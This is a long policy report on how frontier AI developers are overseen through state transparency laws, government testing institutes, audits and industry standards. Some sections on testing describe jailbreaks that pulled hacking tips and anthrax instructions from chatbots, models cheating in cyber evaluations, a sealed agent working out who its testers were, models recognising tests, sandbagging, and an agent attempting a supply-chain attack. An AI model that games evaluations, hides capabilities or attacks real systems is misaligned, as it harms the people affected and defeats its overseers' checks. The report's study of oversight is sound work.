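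Most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" without any way to measure them. Several judged their risks relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Seven frameworks had nothing on internal audit.

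Some of this flexibility is sensible, since nobody can specify in advance how to contain an ability that no model yet has. But it also makes a framework hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to pause at a measured level of risk than a promise to "consider" pausing. Because the most specific frameworks carry the greatest legal risk, the penalty gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

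SB 53 and the EU code do address one of Stelling and colleagues' criticisms, that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. In California, large developers must now publish a justification for any material change, and signatories of the EU code must log what they changed and why. New York also requires more in the original document, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. The New York office can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists among the law's main features.

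### What the reports leave out

In all three states, a developer has to publish a model report only when it makes a model available to a third party, so it never has to publish one for a model that only its own staff use. This is a serious omission, because the Hugging Face break-in began with internal work.

The states instead require large developers to send confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets developers choose another "reasonable schedule" if they inform the state, while New York and Illinois must agree to the change. None of the laws specifies how long or detailed a summary must be.

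Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the EU code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway. The European Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and not the separate reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models.

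The three states also let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These grounds for redaction are legitimate, but the state laws give the agencies no express right to read the full version of a framework or model report, so officials may see only what the public sees. Illinois lets the outside auditor read the full version. The EU's AI Office receives frameworks unredacted, which is one advantage of a system that keeps most reports confidential.

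The public will learn little about incidents under either system. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Only a handful of companies now train models above the threshold, so an agency that received two reports in a year would struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies filed them.

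Governments also need staff to read the reports. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system, in shares set by the state. SB 53 contains no such fee and assigns the work to an office that mainly handles earthquakes, floods and wildfires. There may soon be far too many models for a few officials to follow. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The AI Office is ahead of the states, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, but its threshold is a tenth of theirs, so it will receive reports on many more models.

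## Government testing: institutes, access and methods

A developer's report contains only what the company has found and decided to write down. Officials who doubt it, or who worry about a danger the company never looked for, have to test the model themselves. Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body for such testing, but only the EU's AI Office can legally demand access to models. The other two depend on agreements with the companies.

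### How a test runs

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The UK technology department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The government won't disclose which models each developer has submitted. When asked in a January 2026 parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

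Once a company agrees to testing, it usually lets the testers send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. Some of the tasks testers choose measure what the model can do, and these work best on a version that never refuses. Other tasks measure how well the safeguards hold, so they need the safeguards switched on. Measuring what the model can do is much harder when the company provides only the finished product.

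Measuring what a model can do takes many attempts and a lot of computing. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Testers also cannot rely on the final score. AISI reported that month that it had found models cheating, for example by breaking a task's stated rules, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to check the record of what the model did at each step to catch this.

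AISI's testers then report to the developer, but the institute can't order a fix or delay a release. In spring 2026 an AISI team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix such flaws and report back (quoted in The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

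Officials can also act on test results themselves. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Within days, the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to the institute's analysis.

### What each level of access allows

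The EU code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by describing what testers can learn from each kind of access.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
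|---|---|---|
| The public version, after release | How the product behaves for ordinary users | The model's full abilities, because safeguards and usage limits get in the way |
| The product before release, with safeguards on | Whether users could get around the safeguards | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| A version that doesn't refuse, with its written reasoning | A better estimate of how much the model could help an attacker | Abilities that the tester's questions fail to bring out |
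| Some internal data, and the ability to train the model further | More precise scores, and abilities that appear only after extra training | Behaviour that testers could find only with full access |
| Full internal access | Dangerous behaviour that questions alone would miss | Whether the released version will behave the same way |

Internal data matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

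Testers also need information about the model. A list of the topics in its training data suggests which dangers to look for, and the company's own test results let outsiders check its safety claims. Companies sometimes share much less. OpenAI once gave the evaluator METR a statement that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which was of some use, but METR could not verify it.

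Companies have reason to limit testers' access, because a tester with detailed internal data could work out parts of a model's design, and a leak could show criminals how to get past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with monitored connections, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, which other industries already use. They suggest basic access for minor updates and full access when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the test.

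UK AISI's place on this scale is unclear. On its website, AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their plans but don't share the details of training.

### The British institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth to hire people who could judge such claims from inside government. The taskforce became the institute in November 2023. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University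 of Oxford, and 23 researchers had joined since October.

The UK institute now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. In July 2026 ministers moved it from the technology department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as announced in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The November Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will probably get only part of it.

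This gives a prime minister a source of advice in addition to the companies. In late November Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis about the risks and asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI capabilities could outpace human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

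The AI Security Institute publishes much of its work, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing. It shares some findings only with companies and other parts of government, so outsiders can't tell how often a company ignored a warning.

### A cyber test and a biological test

In summer 2026 AISI compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models with those of closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

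That result is more useful to a government than a single model's score. It suggests officials may have about half a year after a closed model shows a new hacking ability to repair systems before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The estimate comes from two models and one institute's tasks, and the lag could differ for other kinds of attack.

Comparisons with people are harder. AISI only estimated how long its simulated network attack would take people, rather than timing hackers on the same network under the same conditions.

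AISI's biological tests include attempts to break safeguards. In May 2026 The New York Times described four experts at the institute asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and step-by-step instructions.

The test showed that skilled people with special software could defeat the safeguards, but not that a novice could, that the instructions would work, or that they were more useful than what a novice could find online. It had no comparison group, and didn't need one to find a flaw in the safeguards. To measure how much a model helps, testers would have to compare novices with and without it in a laboratory. Such a trial takes far longer than a few hours of prompting, and companies rarely give testers that much time before a release.

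AISI has also studied safeguards for open-weight models that design proteins. One safeguard is for developers to remove dangerous biological data before training. In October the institute found that this worked and was selective, but that users might be able to undo it by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). Testing only the original model would not reveal this weakness.

### The law Britain has not passed

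The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It first planned a short bill requiring them to submit models to AISI for testing. Ministers delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025. They promised a broader bill instead. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that there was still no government bill in September 2026.

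The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. It has no government backing, and such bills rarely become law. Members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems or data centres. The government rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain can't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not stop misuse elsewhere (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)).

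The Lords wanted to add those powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government does intend to pass. The bill would make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was also considering how to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

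In a statement on 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can still decline both the request and the offer.

### CAISI and the end of its public reports

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It worked closely with its British counterpart, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI early in Trump's second term. It kept testing American models for risks such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and also evaluates foreign ones.

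In May 2026 the administration announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to CAISI's existing work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had ordered its removal. The article also reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Order 14409.

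These accounts rely on unnamed sources, who disagreed about the motive. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing and the whole administration was working closely together. De Mooy argues that officials should at least publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long reviews took and how they ended.

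The pause continued after the work on the framework ended, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its research. Partners have published some of its work, including Scale AI's chemistry test. A joint assessment that AISI published in July found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

CAISI also has little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million, just over a sixth of AISI's budget. AISI has more than three times as many staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its current role into law.

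The centre's expertise hasn't given it much influence. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the June export controls, but that the results had little effect on the decision. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents published with their summer models, credited AISI with finding several flaws and didn't credit CAISI with any. Secrecy may partly explain this, since CAISI could have reported flaws that the companies did not mention.

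In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that political staff might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Without public reports, outsiders could not check whether findings had been changed.

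### The AI Office's power and the Mythos agreement

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine.

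The Commission could not yet enforce these powers when Mythos Preview appeared, so it had to negotiate for access. It obtained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, and on 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, though the terms were unclear. According to PPC Land, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments.

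Enforcement since August has strengthened the Commission's position, but the act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. It probably wouldn't help the AI Office examine a model that a developer offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The US government could also use export controls to forbid access that the Commission demands, which would leave the AI Office with a legal right to test a model but no practical way to do it.

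### Short windows and late changes

AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the EU code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious flaws, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A clean result after a few days is therefore little evidence about dangers that the testers had not prepared for.

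A longer testing window gives the developer more time to change the model. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Mowshowitz noted a substantial gap between the version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested and the later one. Testers could start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version, but that would take more of the company's time just before a launch, when it has the least to spare.

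### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests. The low rate could have meant that the model was honest or that it had recognised the tests.

AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform to see how much a model could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. The institute has also evaluated ten ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

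More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in summer 2026, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). The institute disclosed the incident, investigated the model's behaviour, tightened the security of its tests and created a new evaluation based on the problem. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

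### When a developer says no

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy.

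Three weeks later, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House wanted American officials to test new models first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI replied that it was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*).

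WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, after work with developers and the US government. The gap in testing was short. A British law requiring tests might not have prevented it, because such a law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, where Mythos 5.1 wasn't available anyway.

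### Staff who come from the companies

The testers' expertise comes largely from the industry they examine. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on model alignment at OpenAI. People with this background know where a company's own tests are likely to be weak, but they may also have friends at the company or hope to return to it.

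The pay gap between government and industry strengthens the second concern. AISI staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions to join. A tester who expects to return to industry has a reason not to anger a future employer. Higher salaries would reduce that pressure, though no government is likely to match what the companies pay.

Shares are easier to deal with because officials can sell them. Hogarth, now the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. He gave up a large gain, as the company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. The jobs that advisers take later can also raise concerns. In a letter published by UK Parliament after the Hugging Face break-in, a parliamentarian was concerned that Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's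 AI adviser and now chair of the public research agency ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role.

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI in April 2026. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which is different from a conflict of interest. His successor, Chris Fall, had held posts at the Energy Department and the White House science office. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that Fall resigned after three months and that the director of NIST took over as acting head.

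## Outside auditors and company-written standards

CAISI and UK AISI test models, but checking whether a developer follows its own safety procedures from day to day is an auditor's job. A tester might count how often a model breaks into a simulated network. An auditor starts from a claim, such as that two employees must approve before any agent can reach the internet, then reads logs and interviews staff to find out whether they do.

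The outcome of an audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. A company that always gets one approval will pass if the standard requires one and fail if it requires two. Whoever writes the standard therefore determines much of the result, and whoever picks and pays the auditor may influence the rest. In the United States, developers currently write most of the standards and pick and pay most of the auditors.

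### The Accord of 29 September

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

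The text began with one of the companies. A source cited in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) said that Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. He sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed AI regulation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg then approached Huang, who helped bring in other companies. Zuckerberg also sent the other executives a draft before the meeting. The process took about a week, compared with roughly ten months for the EU code.

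The Accord fills one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
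2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Listed companies manage financial risk in much the same way. The Accord also covers training, so an auditor could examine the kind of internal work that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The public reports under state law leave out this kind of work.

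In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The fourth layer will also be a weaker check at Meta than elsewhere, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

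Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". A company that lies about its audits could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive their customers.

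Even so, the Accord was a change of position for the administration. David Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". According to Eastland, officials had also distrusted the groups best placed to do them because many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often want to slow AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, so they gave up little by signing.

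### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names the three vice-chairs as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

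The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days to report to Trump, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. The charter reportedly covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties, the potential harm of overregulation, and whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. At the first meeting, members commissioned the PCAST risk report but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run the working group on the Accord.

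The task force handled its first case without new powers. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the public wanted the government to play that role. But the task force can't fine a company for breaking the Accord, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the task force lacked authority from Congress.

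On 3 December, task force members met the six companies and set deadlines, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

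Because of the order of these dates, the auditors will have a client for up to a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against. They could use the time to learn how the company works or to help write the standards, but if they helped write them, they would later be judging their own work. American securities rules bar accounting firms from designing a client's financial systems and then auditing them for this reason. The standards are also due about two weeks before the task force's report, so the companies will have settled their minimum before the government publishes any view of what it should be.

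### Audit duties in Illinois and the EU

Illinois will legally require annual independent audits from 2028, so a developer can't quietly drop them when a launch is running late. But the auditors will compare the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote. An audit will be most useful where that framework gives numbers, names the person responsible or sets a deadline.

The EU code's external evaluators instead test models, much as UK AISI does, and the AI Office judges whether the company's procedures comply with the law. The code is stricter than the Accord about who qualifies. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not meet the code's requirement for financial independence, whereas the Accord asks for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. But the code allows two exemptions from outside testing, and the Accord has no equivalent.

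Neither arrangement gives buyers or officials a way to tell which auditors are good. California has begun to address this with new laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Who writes the standards

The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They already had a venue for this in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as assessing biological risks and writing safety frameworks. Its members have also agreed to share information about flaws in their models and threats to them.

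The forum can work quickly because all its members have built frontier models. Outsiders have no vote, and members do not have to publish their disagreements. The forum's documents are not binding, but they can acquire legal weight. Under the EU code's definition of best practice, the AI Office may come to expect a method that all the forum's members adopt.

NIST, the US standards agency, also relies on industry but works more openly. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment, and in 2024 it released draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Companies, universities and campaign groups belong to its AI consortium. NIST cannot enforce its guidance, which becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

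CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three bodies recognised to write formal standards in Europe. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, in which experts from national standards organisations negotiate the text. Companies supply many of the experts because the work is slow, highly technical and usually unpaid. The Commission asked for AI Act standards in 2023, mostly for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and the committee missed its original deadline. Companies that follow a European standard are presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it. A public authority therefore makes the final decision on a text that industry largely wrote, whereas the Accord has no such step.

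### Why cooperation raises antitrust questions

The signatories compete with each other, and American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate joint standards because such standards can make products safer or more compatible, but they are much harsher on rivals who agree to limit what they sell. It would probably be legal for six developers to agree on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Agreeing not to release any model above a certain score until the spring would carry far more legal risk, even if safety were their only motive.

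Plaintiffs have already filed suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's regular meetings could raise similar concerns. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, arguing that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one.

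Companies can also use a standard to shut out competitors who have no part in writing it. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code, which many states routinely adopted as law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel company behind the plan was not immune from antitrust liability. Frontier developers could do something similar by writing a control that only a company with closed weights can satisfy and persuading customers to insist on it.

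Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a government rule, even if the rule would hurt a rival. So the six companies may face less antitrust risk in asking Congress for a common standard than in writing one themselves. Ferguson's seat on the task force gives them direct contact with one antitrust enforcer, but it doesn't protect them from the Justice Department, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages.

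### The proposed AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor could conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, this is the best current practice |
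| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of systems and processes, with few assumptions | The same, with much more confidence, but without excluding serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's account independently | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything that matters | No |

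A company might claim that two employees approve an agent's access to the internet. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the procedure and a set of approvals that the company selected. At AAL-2, the auditor could choose cases from the logs and question the engineers involved. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the logs were complete and that no agents were running on machines the company hadn't mentioned. Nobody yet knows how to do that across a large developer's data centres without exposing its secrets.

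The Accord does not specify what an auditor may see. If each company decides for itself, most of the first audits will probably be at AAL-1. A statement that the controls work would then depend heavily on the company's own account.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A company may change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit, so each finding should list the conditions on which it depends and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An annual audit like the one in Illinois suits matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but is much less suitable for a model that the developer updates every few weeks.

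Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and would be natural candidates for the work. They know first-hand what companies currently let outsiders see, but they would also benefit if governments required companies to give more access.

### Who pays the auditor

Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, often uses examples from finance to explain his plans for AI. He has pointed to risk-management models used by the SEC and the Federal Reserve. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he also compares the task force's approach to the SEC's, which promoted investment while protecting investors.

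Financial audit resembles the Accord in that companies pay the firms that check them, but it has safeguards that make this arrangement tolerable, almost all of which the Accord lacks. Accountants measure a company against detailed public standards that it didn't write. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises, then inspects the accountants. National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* describes how PCAOB inspectors look at a firm's leadership, independence and pay, and separately re-examine individual audits. They choose those audits by risk and review 50 to 60 a year at the largest firms, so an auditor who goes easy on a client knows that an inspector may later review the work.

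Frontier AI has no such inspector. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a developer. In July the administration considered a related idea, an industry-backed regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the idea and that it resembled a plan from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Accord did not set up a regulator.

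In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl doubts that government licences would be enough, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid these agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top grade could go to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government certification, but they lost fees as soon as a bank left, while any penalty was years away. Scholl adds that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

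He criticizes a scheme in which certification would partly protect developers from liability, which gives them a reason to look for a lenient auditor. The Accord offers no such protection, so companies have less reason to do this. But the market is so small that an AI auditor that offends one of six clients may lose a large part of its income, whereas a rating agency that lost one bank had others.

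Most current evaluators are non-profits, which reduces the pressure to please a paying client but doesn't remove their need for access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund them, what they may see or whom they report to. Auditors also need employees who will talk candidly. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

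## Advice and rules in China, South Korea and Japan

Like American companies, Chinese companies help write AI safety standards, but they do so on state-run committees, alongside government institutes and police researchers. South Korea and Japan mostly consult companies through expert councils and public comment. Of the three countries, only China requires developers to test a public AI service and file the results before release.

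### Who writes China's standards

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards, including the main one for generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The rest are universities, laboratories and state bodies, including the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

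TC260 had issued an earlier version in February 2024 as a technical document, which let it skip the usual open call for drafters. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, says TC260 chose this form because companies urgently needed to know how to comply with new rules on generative AI. None of the principal drafters was European. TC260 later said the document had achieved "a good consensus among various regulators and companies", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard*.

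That is the committee's own account, and the standard doesn't show who proposed or resisted a clause, so company influence is much harder to trace than in California or the EU. The text became more detailed over time. CSET, which published the English translation, notes that the final version adds procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. So the companies on the committee did not stop it from adding requirements, though CSET thinks it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter ones in such a competitive industry.

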